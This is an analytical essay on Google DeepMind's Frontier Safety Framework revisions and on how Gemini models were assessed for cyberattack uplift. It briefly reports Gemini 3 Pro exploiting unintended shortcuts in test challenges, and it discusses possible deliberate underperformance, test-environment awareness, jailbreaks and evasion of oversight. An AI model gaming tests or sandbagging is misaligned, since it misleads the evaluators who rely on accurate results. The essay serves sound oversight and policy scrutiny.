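Under version 3.0, a model reaches cyber uplift level 1 if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the damage an attack would do multiplied by the chance that it happens. If a blackout would cost $1 billion and has a 5 per cent chance, the expected harm is $50 million. A model that raised the chance to 15 per cent would add $100 million to the expected harm.

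The new definition measures what the framework is meant to prevent. A tenfold fall in the cost of an attack doesn't always lead to much more damage, and a smaller fall can lead to a great deal. Take two invented models:

- Model A cuts the cost of stealing a company's data to a tenth. Attackers are short of suitable targets, so the number of successful thefts rises only from four a year to five. If each does $100 million of damage, the model adds $100 million a year.
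- Model B cuts the cost of attacking a power grid only to a third, but raises the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1 to 20 per cent. If an attack does $10 billion of damage, the model adds $1.9 billion a year in expected harm.

Only model A meets the cost test in version 2.0, but model B is far more dangerous and better fits the level's definition in version 3.0. Google DeepMind warned in version 2.0 that its levels might not correspond closely to real harm. It dropped that warning from version 3.0, which makes harm part of the definition.

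The drawback is that the level no longer has a numerical threshold. Google doesn't define "severe", and the phrase containing it can be read in at least two ways. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion blackout from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, which adds $10 million of expected harm. The model probably wouldn't qualify if the added harm itself has to be severe, but it might if a severe event only has to become more likely. Google also removed version 2.0's examples of high-impact attacks, such as disrupting the key systems of a well-defended organisation.

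To apply the old definition, testers needed to estimate what an attack cost with and without the model. They now also need to estimate roughly how many more attacks would follow, how often those would succeed and how much damage they would do. Those figures depend on attackers and defenders as much as on the model, so a model could be above the level one year and below it the next just because companies had become quicker at repairing their software. An estimate of expected harm also rests on many more assumptions than an estimate of cost, which outsiders could dispute if Google publishes them.

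The change of baseline, by contrast, makes the level easier to reach. Suppose an attack costs $1 million without generative AI, $500,000 with the tools of 2024 and $80,000 with a new model. The new model makes the attack about six times cheaper than it was with the 2024 tools, but more than twelve times cheaper than it was without generative AI. Google had already asked the experts in its cost survey to assume that they were working without AI tools, so the survey's figures fit the new baseline better than the old one. But the baseline will become harder to estimate as more attackers use AI, because the evidence on unaided attacks will get older.

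It's therefore unclear whether the new level is higher or lower than the one it replaced. "Not reached" results from before and after September 2025 are based on different definitions of the level, even though its name is the same.

### The missing autonomy level

The old autonomy level covered automated attacks on organisations with weak security, and version 3.0 has no replacement for it. The new version still covers automated attacks on well-defended targets, since a model that could carry out a high-impact attack alone would help an attacker a great deal.

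If a criminal used a model to attack 20,000 small firms and did $30,000 of damage to each, the total would be $600 million, but no single attack would be high-impact. Whether the campaign counts depends on whether Google treats it as one attack or 20,000, which the definition leaves unclear. Google's researchers included WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself between organisations, in their survey of major attacks, which suggests that they might treat the campaign as one attack.

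The cyber level also does not cover a model that attacks a system on its own initiative. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind defines misuse as the use of a model by "threat actors" and deals with models that escape human control in a separate section on misalignment.

Google gave no specific reason for removing the autonomy level. Flynn and colleagues said only that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The list of past changes in version 3.0 gives only the dates of the two earlier versions. Google DeepMind explained more in February 2025, when it removed a different category, on autonomous models in general. A footnote in version 2.0 said that the section on misalignment now covered most of the advanced risk, and that misuse of such models would need no special safeguards at release.

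Google may have reasoned that a framework for severe harm could reasonably leave attacks on poorly defended organisations to ordinary safeguards, since it had acknowledged from the start that people with limited expertise could already carry them out. But the autonomy level existed because a model could multiply those attacks, and that danger was growing. Deep Think had just solved every medium challenge in the autonomous offence suite, and a stronger successor might have made it difficult to defend another finding that the autonomy level had not been reached. There is no evidence that this prospect influenced the decision, although a short explanation from Google would have helped to rule it out.

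Readers no longer got a separate verdict on whether a Gemini model could attack weak targets by itself. Within two months, Google also retired the autonomous offence suite, which had produced the scores most relevant to that question.

### The pause that dropped out

Google DeepMind had already softened its wording on pauses from "would" in version 1.0 to "may involve" in version 2.0. Version 3.0 keeps most of the surrounding passage on response plans but omits the sentence about a pause, and version 3.1 doesn't restore it. METR (2025) lists conditions for halting deployment among the common elements of AI companies' safety policies.

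This has a limited effect on releases, because Google still can't release a model at the critical level until an internal reviewer accepts a safety case showing that its safeguards are adequate.

Google's position on development is less clear. It treats further work on a model at the critical level as acceptable if the model's weights are adequately secured, and doesn't require safeguards against misuse at that stage. This seems to imply that work should stop if security is inadequate, but Google doesn't say so. In version 3.0, Google introduced these conditions with "for example", which left room for others. It removed those words in version 3.1, which made the conditions firmer.

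Neither version mentions a pause for a model between the alert and the critical level. The practical loss is small, because the earlier wording, "may involve", didn't oblige Google to do anything. But readers could see from it that an alert could, in a bad enough case, stop a product.

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 also omit version 2.0's requirement that internal governance bodies review and approve the response plan after an alert, a less visible cut that may matter more. Reviewers must still approve safety cases, and someone at Google presumably still approves the response plans.

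### Moving the alert threshold

Under version 2.0, Google could already adjust an alert threshold if progress was so fast that the safety buffer had become too small. That normally means triggering the alert earlier. Version 3.1 keeps this rule, and also says the response plan may include updating the threshold if a model triggers an alert but the risk remains acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level. Under version 3.0, the plan for such a model might have added more assessments instead.

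There is a good case for allowing this. Suppose the critical level is at 100 on some ability scale, and models gain 10 points between one full assessment and the next. An alert threshold at 90 would give one round of warning. If Google had set it at 60, successive models at 62, 72, 82 and 92 would all trigger the same alert, though only the last is one step from the critical level. Moving the threshold to 90 would make the alert useful again. Deep Think's alert had much the same problem, since readers learned nothing from it that they hadn't learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

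The glossary in version 3.1 provides another argument for raising the alert threshold. Google DeepMind defines response plans there as those it puts in place when a model reaches a "new" alert threshold, and a threshold is no longer new once one model has reached it. On a literal reading, Google DeepMind would write one plan for the first cyber alert and wouldn't have to write another until a model reached the critical level. Raising the alert threshold would create a new one, so Google DeepMind would have to write another plan when a model reached it.

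But a raised threshold gives less protection if Google misjudges the pace of progress. If models in the example began to gain 20 points at a time, the next two after the model at 62 would be at 82 and 102. With the threshold at 90, the model at 82 would not trigger an alert, and the next model would already be past the critical level. With the threshold at 60, Google would have been on alert throughout. Keeping the threshold too low creates some unnecessary work, but setting it too high can leave Google without enough time to build safeguards.

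Google would also be moving the threshold after seeing which model had reached it. It publishes neither the cyber threshold nor its response plans, and version 3.1 doesn't require it to announce a change. It could raise the threshold after one model's alert, test a stronger model, and truthfully report that it hadn't reached the alert threshold. Readers would conclude that the danger had decreased. The two conditions for a change offer some protection, but Google doesn't define "acceptable" or "distant" and judges for itself whether the conditions are met.

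Most of this worry would go away if Google announced each change before testing the next model, gave its reasons, and reported the next result against both the old and new thresholds. It could do this without revealing the score that triggers an alert.

Version 3.1 also changes what an alert can be based on. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind described a "specific" threshold for a set of tests. Version 3.0 made an exception for AI research, where Google could rely on evidence of its own progress instead of test scores. In version 3.1, the threshold for any critical level can be based on test results, expert assessments and other sources of information.

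Expert judgment could improve alerts. Benchmark challenges become too easy or turn out to be faulty, and a security specialist might notice a dangerous skill that no benchmark covers. If an outside tester found that a model could move through a defended network unnoticed, it would be foolish to ignore the finding because the model scored just below the alert threshold.

However, experts already assessed how close the model was to the critical level once there was an alert. Basing the alert on a test score alone ensured that this assessment took place even if everyone involved thought it unnecessary. If expert opinion also helps to decide whether there is an alert, the people who would carry out the assessment can decide that it isn't needed. Google doesn't specify what happens when a model scores highly but the experts aren't worried. A rule that either a high score or the experts could trigger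 an alert, but neither could cancel it, would keep the benefit of expert judgment without this risk.

It's also unclear how large Google now intends the buffer to be. In 2025 it described its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels, but the glossary in version 3.1 places them "marginally earlier". The new wording may just be loose, but if Google means it literally, the cyber alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached would have to move up.

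The list of changes in version 3.1 mentions "more detail on our risk management process" but not alerts. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) counts that extra detail among three "editorial" changes. That is a fair description of the list, but the new alert rules are more than an editorial change.

### Releasing a model at the critical level

Version 3.0 required a safety case before any external release, which closed the gap that had let Google release a trial version to the public without one. It also called for a risk assessment "for" a new model's first external release. Version 3.1 requires that assessment "prior to" the release, so Google can no longer release a new model to the public as "experimental" and finish the assessment afterwards.

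Google first checks later versions of the same model using information such as their size, origins and scores on general benchmarks. It "may" also run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations. These optional cyber tests are more useful, because general benchmarks are a weak guide to hacking ability.

The exemption for small, low-risk releases in effect lets Google skip the measurement, but reviewers must then assume that the model has reached the critical level. A footnote in version 3.1 adds that this includes a safety case where a model has reached that level.

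The exemption is weak because it assumes that a small release is low-risk. Google sets no maximum number of users, and selected users may get a more dangerous product than the public does. Help Net Security reported that when Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, it planned to give trusted defenders a version without cyber guardrails. Vetting makes misuse less likely, but one stolen account would give an attacker a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Google's report on Argon does assess the model against the cyber level, so the company didn't use the exemption to avoid testing it altogether.

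In version 2.0, Google DeepMind listed the likelihood and consequences of misuse as factors in a safety case. Version 3.0 added the abilities of other companies' models and the record of past misuse, though a model with a new ability has little such record.

Under the new baseline, Google measures a model's uplift against a world with no generative AI, so it can't avoid the critical level by pointing out that rival models offer the same help. Rivals count only when Google decides whether to release the model. Suppose an attack costs $1 million without AI, $200,000 with a rival's public model and $180,000 with Google's. Google's model gives a great deal of uplift, but releasing it adds little to what attackers can already do. To use this argument, though, Google has to know that the rival model is at the same level and is easier to misuse, and version 3.1 doesn't specify how it would establish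 either.

A similar change in the security rules is harder to defend. Under version 2.0, Google could relax its recommended security if comparable models were already widely available and had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, it's enough that comparable models are publicly available with weaker security. Google could now justify weaker protection by pointing to a rival model that had already helped someone attack a hospital, which the old wording didn't allow.

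Version 3.1 sets a somewhat better standard for safeguards. In version 3.0, a safety case could rest on the argument that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) had made the risk "substantially lower" than it would be without safeguards. In version 3.1, the equivalent example is evidence that attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards. If safeguards stopped 90 per cent of attempts, the version 3.0 argument might succeed, but an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would still have about an 88 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

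Google also acknowledges in version 3.1 that it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the level, because it can't always foresee what will be suitable. That's reasonable for details such as which requests to block. But the alert is meant to give Google time to prepare, and Google would waste that time if it left the main decisions until a model reached the level.

### Security level 2+

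For the move from level 2 to "2+" in version 3.1, Google DeepMind gives examples of the added measures:

- specialist teams that look for insider threats, along with background checks and ID verification
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted material
- exercises that imitate advanced hacking groups
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

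These measures partly address the concern that level 2 was too weak to stop well-resourced attackers. It is unclear how much Google had to improve, because the measures are only examples and Google lists background checks among its existing baseline controls elsewhere in version 3.1.

Google raised the level but left the accompanying reasoning unchanged. In both versions, it notes that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but argues that automated defence and other adaptation would limit the damage from a theft, so higher security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation. The new measures are meant for criminals and insiders, and largely don't address well-resourced states. Google can reply that keeping out a determined state is far more expensive.

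Both versions also allow Google to publish the weights of a model at the critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Anyone could then remove the safeguards, so a safety case for such a release would need to rely on something else, such as the existence of equally capable open models.

### No tracked level for cyber

Tracked capability levels are the largest addition in version 3.1, and Google may create more of them as its analysis develops. For now, a model that could help cause significant but not severe harm with chemical or biological weapons must go through a proportionate process of safeguards and review before release, while a model that could cause the same amount of harm through hacking doesn't have to. The contents list for Google's Gemini 4 Argon report reflects this difference by listing assessments against both a critical and a tracked level for weapons,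 but only a critical level for cyber.

The cyber alert doesn't fill this gap, because it leads to a response plan that may contain no new safeguards. A tracked level requires Google to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it would suit the attacks that the autonomy level used to cover. For example, automated break-ins at thousands of small firms might not cause severe harm, but many people would consider them significant.

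A staff member at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reviewed version 3.1 on the frontierrisk blog in a personal capacity. The reviewer calls the new version a "meaningful improvement" and particularly likes the tracked levels, because Google now has to manage some risks before they become severe. The reviewer also welcomes level 2+, at a time when AI companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious threat, and finds the risk process easier to follow. The reviewer tentatively approves of Google keeping a single framework, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to comply with Californian and European rules.

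The review's main criticism is that Google still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability. Google may involve external experts "as needed", but doesn't specify when, what they will see or what role they will have. The review contrasts this with Anthropic, which has promised to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. It also asks Google to explain the difference between significant and severe harm. The review makes that point about weapons, but it applies at least as strongly to cyber, where "severe" has replaced the only number in the definition.

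On governance, frontierrisk asks who makes which decisions, who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. Its review doesn't discuss the new power to move an alert threshold, but the same questions apply to it. Version 3.1 doesn't specify who would decide if one team wanted to raise the cyber threshold and another wanted to keep it where it was.

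## Gemini 3 Pro: a stronger model, the same verdict

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, two months after publishing version 3.0 of the framework. It solved 11 of the 12 hard cyber challenges in the key skills benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved six. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold for cyber uplift level 1 but hadn't reached the level. It had concluded the same about the Gemini 2.5 models, judging them below the level because they failed so many hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro failed only one, so Google relied on a new, harder test.

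### What the model could save an attacker

Google DeepMind asked how much Gemini 3 Pro could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks if someone built it into a larger AI system. The company studied past attacks, including targeted ransomware, data theft, state espionage, attacks on critical national infrastructure, and worms, which spread between computers by themselves.

Google can calculate a possible saving from its estimates of what each phase of an attack costs and how much of it AI could automate. Suppose exploit work makes up 40 per cent of an attack's cost, movement through the network 35 per cent, and everything else 25 per cent. If AI could automate four-fifths of the exploit work, half of the movement and a fifth of the rest, it would remove 54.5 per cent of the cost and make the attack 2.2 times cheaper. This is what AI might save in the future, so Google still needs test results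 to judge how much of the saving Gemini 3 Pro already offers. It published neither its estimates for individual attacks nor an overall figure for the model.

Google also used the cost estimates to judge how well its safeguards would work. In the example, blocking all help with exploits would leave the attack only 1.3 times cheaper, but blocking help with a cheap phase would make little difference.

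### Nearly all of the old test, none of the new one

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key skills benchmark, hard | 6/12 | 4/12 | 11/12 |
| Complete attacks with several stages (new) | not published | not published | 0/13 |
| Autonomous offence suite | 86/102 | 89/102 | retired |

Only the hard key skills challenges allow a comparison between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and it isn't exact. Google made a few challenges harder after June and doesn't specify whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of six, which it compares with Gemini 3 Pro's 11, comes from the old or the updated version. If it comes from the old version, the model improved by more than the difference between the scores. However, Gemini 3 Pro had better tools and more steps per attempt, which could explain part of the increase. Extra attempts don't explain it, because Gemini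 3 Pro had fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Chance probably doesn't explain it either. If two equally capable models each attempted a separate random sample of 12 challenges and solved 17 between them, the split would be at least as uneven as 11 to six only about 7 per cent of the time.

On two of the 11 challenges, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts read the records of those attempts and decided the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have solved them as intended. Google therefore counted both, the cautious choice because it made the model look more dangerous. Without them the score would be nine, and two equally capable models would produce a split at least as uneven as nine and six about 40 per cent of the time.

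The blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 3*, finds the shortcuts more troubling than ordinary solutions because the model had in effect hacked the test itself. This concern is reasonable, since real attackers take the easiest route, and noticing one that the designers overlooked is a similar skill to finding an unknown flaw. How similar depends on the shortcut. Guessing where the flag is stored is much less impressive than breaking into the server through an unplanned weakness, and Google didn't describe either case.

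Gemini 3 Pro also has an optional Deep Think mode for difficult problems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the safety results in that mode as "consistent" with the main assessment but gives no separate cyber scores.

### The case for "not reached"

Google's argument that the model was still below the critical level has four steps:

1. The hard key skills challenges each test one difficult task, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Solving 11 of 12 puts Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold.
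2. The new challenges are more realistic because the model has to complete several stages of an attack in sequence.
3. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 new challenges.
4. Cybersecurity experts reviewed the results and determined that the model was below the critical level. Google found the results of outside tests consistent with its own.

The obvious objection is that Google changed the test once a model had passed it. In August, Google DeepMind described the harder challenges that Deep Think struggled with as "representative of real-world scenarios". Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of the hard challenges, and Google switched to a more realistic set. Zvi complains that the model passed the old test and failed a new one that Google wasn't showing to anyone.

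Google has a good reply to part of this. A model that can't write an exploit in a simple exercise is unlikely to save a professional attacker much money, so failing the old test was useful evidence that a model was below the critical level. Passing it didn't have to count as proof that a model had reached that level, because a model that can write the exploit may still be unable to do much of the remaining work. Google had also started work on the harder set because it expected models to outgrow the old one.

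Still, a developer can always build a harder test. Unless it decides beforehand which result would show that a model has reached the level, it could keep replacing the tests that new models pass with harder ones they fail, and never change its verdict.

The score of 0 out of 13 is fairly strong evidence that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't complete such attacks alone. If a model had a 50 per cent chance of completing each stage of a five-stage attack, it would complete the whole attack in about 3 per cent of attempts. Over 75 attempts, the number Google reports for Gemini 3 Pro, it would have a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Such a model would almost certainly complete some of the 13 challenges. Gemini 3 Pro's failures therefore suggest that most of the challenges had at least one stage it could hardly ever pass.

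This reasoning assumes that the model had 75 attempts at each new challenge and enough steps to finish. Google didn't report the number of attempts or the step limit separately for the new set. A step limit that is generous for one task could stop a long attack halfway through. Google called the results "preliminary", although it wrote that they "confirm" the verdict.

The result is much weaker evidence about uplift, because a specialist could complete the stage where the model got stuck and have the model do the rest. Google didn't publish which stages the model completed.

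The verdict depends on the model's failures, so it would not be valid if the model had failed on purpose. Google found no sign of this in its checks, but it reports reading records by hand only for the tests on AI research and misalignment. In some of those records, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in an artificial environment. Deliberate failure probably does not explain the cyber result, since a model trying to hide its hacking ability would be unlikely to solve 11 of the 12 hard challenges. Still, it would have taken little effort to read a sample of attempts at the 13 new challenges as a precaution.

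### What would have reversed the verdict

Google didn't say how many of the 13 challenges a model must complete to reach the critical level. A fixed number might not be suitable, because the set covers seven types of attack and some are much more dangerous than others. Completing three attacks on ordinary websites could matter less than completing one that uses an unknown flaw to enter a well-defended network.

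Google's rule for uncertain cases allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards. Under this rule, one complete attack on a well-defended target should have made a plain "not reached" hard to justify.

The same rule makes the verdict harder to defend. Google could conclude "not reached" only if it was confident enough to rule the level out after allowing for gaps in its evidence. The old benchmark could no longer provide that confidence, and Google had only preliminary results from the new one. The experts may have had good reasons for their confidence, but Google published their conclusion without an estimate of the model's uplift or an explanation of how they had allowed for uncertainty.

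A different verdict might not have stopped the release or changed the model's safeguards. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind would have needed a safety case, which could rest on evidence that safeguards had made the risk "substantially lower". Google had already assessed that its cyber safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro "substantially reduce the risk posed", but reviewers would have had to examine the evidence for that claim before the release.

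### Reading expected harm from test scores

Version 3.0 defines the cyber level by additional expected harm, and Google claimed that its new assessments measured this harm more directly. But it said its cyber tests aimed to estimate "the average amount of cost reduction" that attackers could expect. It did not estimate how many more attacks would follow or how much damage they would do.

For one type of attack, the additional expected harm per year is:

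*D* × (*a*₁*s*₁ − *a*₀*s*₀)

Here *D* is the damage from a successful attack, *a* is the number of attempts per year and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The subscript 1 means with the model, and 0 means without it. Challenge scores provide some evidence about *s*₁ and indirect evidence about *a*₁, because attackers may try more often when attacks are cheaper. They provide no evidence about *D*.

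Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year, each with a 20 per cent chance of doing $500 million of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If a model halves the cost of an attempt, attackers with a fixed budget might make 20 attempts, which would add $1 billion to the expected harm. But if they only have enough skilled people for 12 attempts, the model adds $200 million, and its test score could be the same in both cases.

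Averages can also hide the most dangerous case. If a model made nine types of attack 20 per cent cheaper and one type 90 per cent cheaper, the average saving would be only 27 per cent. If that one type were an attack on power grids, it could account for most of the additional harm.

Rodriguez and colleagues proposed tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of groceries. This method can show that attacks have become cheaper, but not how many more attacks people will carry out as a result.

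Test scores can therefore support a verdict of "not reached" when they are so low that a model could hardly save attackers anything. Scores alone can't show whether a much more capable model would cause severe harm. Gemini 3 Pro could do most of the hard individual tasks but no complete attack, so its scores are consistent with a wide range of possible harm.

In other parts of the assessment, Google used more direct evidence of a model's effect on people. To study manipulation, it recruited 610 people and compared those who talked to a chatbot with those who read flashcards. For biological weapons, it considered early results from an outside trial in which some novices did laboratory work with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had only the internet. Both studies compare what people do with and without a model, though neither fully measures expected harm. Google reported no such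 study for cyber.

The change to a harm-based definition also affected the alerts. Deep Think had triggered the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August, though Google later concluded that the model was below the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro didn't trigger that alert under version 3.0, which Google described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It still triggered the cyber alert, which Google attributed to its success on the hard challenges. This suggests that those challenges determine whether the alert is triggered.

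### The outside tests

The outside testers built tasks around realistic situations in which a model could help an attacker. They drew loosely on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, and the Unified Kill Chain, which describes the phases of an attack. They found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some tasks, such as using tools for a clearly defined purpose and basic reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). It did better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

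Google considered these findings consistent with its own and used them in reaching the verdict. But they add little support for "not reached". The model was faster than a human, which is evidence that it could save attackers time, and its difficulty with hard tasks means little unless we know how hard they were. Google's own "hard" challenges were at the level of an experienced professional, and the model solved nearly all of them.

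The testers also worked with an earlier version of the model. Google checked that the final version wasn't materially more capable, so this is a smaller problem than the missing scores. Google also didn't name the testers. One reader of Zvi's review asked why, pointing out that named testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts.

Based on the test scores and Anthropic's recent reports of cyberattacks, Zvi believes that Gemini 3 Pro probably gives attackers substantial help and that Google is downplaying it. Zvi still doesn't think the model poses a frontier safety problem or that releasing it was a mistake. These views are compatible because a model can help attackers considerably without causing severe additional harm. The published evidence makes substantial help quite plausible but doesn't settle whether the harm would be severe.

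### Safeguards and disclosure

Google explained its cyber safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro more clearly than those for Gemini 2.5. It aims to block answers that give concrete help with an attack and allow those that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. The model is allowed to analyse publicly known exploits and discuss defensive programming. It is also allowed to answer general questions about attack techniques if they don't concern a specific target and the answers are easy to find online.

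These rules let security professionals do much of their ordinary work, but attackers can abuse them too. Someone planning a break-in can leave out the target's name or split the job into harmless-looking questions. Known exploits also still work against organisations that haven't installed the patches. Filters that examine one request at a time would probably miss some of this misuse, so monitoring an account over many conversations would help. Google described such monitoring for Deep Think's weapons safeguards, but didn't mention it for Gemini 3 Pro.

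Internal and external teams test whether users can get around the safeguards. Google didn't publish the results, so readers can't check its claim that the safeguards substantially reduce the risk. The Google DeepMind model card lists vulnerability to jailbreaks as one of the model's main risks, and says this has improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro but is "still an open research problem". Zvi writes that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, got past the safeguards right away, as happens with every new model.

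| Cyber disclosure | Gemini 2.5 Pro or Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First details of framework test results | About five weeks after the release of 2.5 Pro | In the month of release |
| Response to the alert | More frequent testing and faster work on mitigations | Continued mitigations |
| Safeguards against misuse | "Deployed mitigations", with no cyber measures named | Types of filter and examples of permitted requests |
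| Outside tests | Comparison of 2.5 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro, no scores | Comparison with people, no scores |
| Protection of the weights | RAND level 2, stated for Deep Think | List of measures, no level stated |
| Review before launch | Responsibility and Safety Council, named for Deep Think | "Internal decision making processes" |

Publishing the results in the month of release was an improvement, since security teams no longer had to wait five weeks to learn of an alert. The examples of permitted requests are also useful because outsiders can test whether the model follows those rules. But Google disclosed less about who approved the release and how well it protected the weights, even though the model was much better at the hard cyber challenges than its predecessors.

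## Gemini 3.1 Pro and the later models of 2026

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Although it was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro, Google judged that it too had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift level 1 but not the level itself. But in October, Google wrote that it couldn't rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was "approaching" the critical level.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Framework version | Finding on cyber uplift level 1 | Access |
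|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 3.0 | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | General release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 3.1 | Google "cannot rule out" that it is "approaching" the level | Trusted defenders first, general release in October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | Not stated | No model card or verdict found | A small group of cyber defenders at first |

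### More capability and fewer numbers

Google ran extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, according to the model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (Google DeepMind, 2026). After that result, Google could no longer assume that the next model would stay below the critical level.

The model stayed below the alert thresholds in every area except cyber, where Google found "an increase" over Gemini 3 Pro but not enough uplift to reach the critical level. Google didn't say how large the increase was, and the card contains no cyber scores.

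Google gave no scores for the only area where the model was above the alert threshold, but it did for some of the areas where the model was below it. On a set of AI research tasks, for example, the model's average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27, measured relative to human performance.

Google referred readers to its report on Gemini 3 Pro, a weaker model, for more detail. On its safety page, Google DeepMind promises "full results" in separate safety reports, but in July 2026 the page listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report.

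The most useful missing number is how many of the 13 complete attacks Gemini 3.1 Pro could carry out. Google had based its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro largely on that model's failure to complete any of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at long tasks in general. Its score rose from 18.4 to 33.5 per cent on APEX-Agents, which tests lengthy professional work, and from 56.9 to 68.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work.

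Neither benchmark measures hacking, but small gains in reliability can greatly improve a model's chance of completing a long attack. If its chance of completing each stage of a five-stage attack rose from 50 to 60 per cent, its chance of completing all five would rise from about 3 to 8 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro might have completed one or two of the 13 attacks, or still none, and readers would interpret the verdict very differently depending on the result.

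Google also tested the model in Deep Think mode. After accounting for the cost of the extra computation, it found that the model did "considerably worse" on cyber tests than in normal mode.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the normal mode solves a challenge in 10 per cent of attempts at $2 each, while Deep Think solves it in 15 per cent of attempts at $20 each. On average, a success costs $20 in normal mode and $133 in Deep Think. An attacker with $200 could make 100 attempts in normal mode and would almost certainly succeed. The same $200 would buy only ten attempts in Deep Think, with an 80 per cent chance of at least one success.

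Deep Think, the more expensive mode, could still be more dangerous when an attacker has only one chance. Google partly addressed this concern by also testing it with a lot of computation, and found no sign that it was more capable than the normal mode.

### Frequent releases of the Flash models

Google's Flash models are smaller and faster than its Pro models, but Gemini 3 Flash was built from Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, as based on Gemini 3 Flash.

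Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September, only three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash (The Next Web, 2026). With releases this frequent, it matters how Google decides whether a model has improved enough to need a full assessment.

Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind measures a model's improvement over the last fully assessed version rather than the last release. This is a sensible rule because it stops small gains from adding up unnoticed. If each of five releases were 10 per cent better than the one before, no single step would look big, but the fifth release would be 61 per cent better than the last fully assessed model.

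These models' cards make it hard to track changes in safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* states that the company has "recently strengthened" its mitigations for the risks the framework covers. The same sentence appears in *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, so readers can't tell whether the company strengthened the mitigations again or copied the sentence. For more about the model's limitations, the 3.8 card refers readers to the 3.7 card, which refers them to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

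Google introduced 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version specialised for finding and fixing security flaws, alongside Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google offered it only to trusted testers and governments, and The Next Web noted that the company didn't say which governments. Restricted access doesn't show that a model has reached a critical level, since a company may limit a security product for other reasons.

*Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that Google's cloud security researchers used the model to find a critical vulnerability in less than two hours. Finding such a flaw usually takes months. Google presented this result as evidence of the product's value to defenders, but it also bears on uplift.

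This comes closer to measuring uplift than a count of captured flags does, because it compares the time taken with the model's help to the time people normally need. But it is a single success that Google chose for a product launch, and the researchers may have had access to source code that an attacker would lack. Even if the time saved were typical, it would apply to only one part of an attack.

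### Gemini 4 Argon comes closer to the critical level

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first gave it only to trusted cyber defenders, through its Fairwind Program. Those defenders and Google's own teams could use a version without cyber guardrails. Help Net Security reported that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release.

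About two weeks later, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and subscribers worldwide, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*. The same month, Google published a 217-page safety report, far more than it had published in this area about any earlier Gemini model.

In a passage of the report that thezvi quotes, Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" cyber uplift level 1 ("unmitigated" means without safeguards). Google made the same finding about the critical level for biological weapons and the tracked level for evading human oversight.

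The wording is hard to match to the framework's categories. An alert threshold is meant to detect, roughly, a model that is "approaching" a critical level, and Google had already concluded that several weaker models had passed it. Read literally, the wording means Google was less certain that Argon was close to the critical level than it had been about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes little sense because Argon is much stronger.

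Google more likely meant that Argon might already have the dangerous capability. It says the finding indicates "a potential for significant uplift" to people planning high-impact attacks, which is close to the definition of the critical level. It also reports adding safeguards in response to the model's new capabilities. thezvi interprets the main finding as a model "potentially crossing key thresholds". However, Google does not state in the passage that Argon had reached the cyber level.

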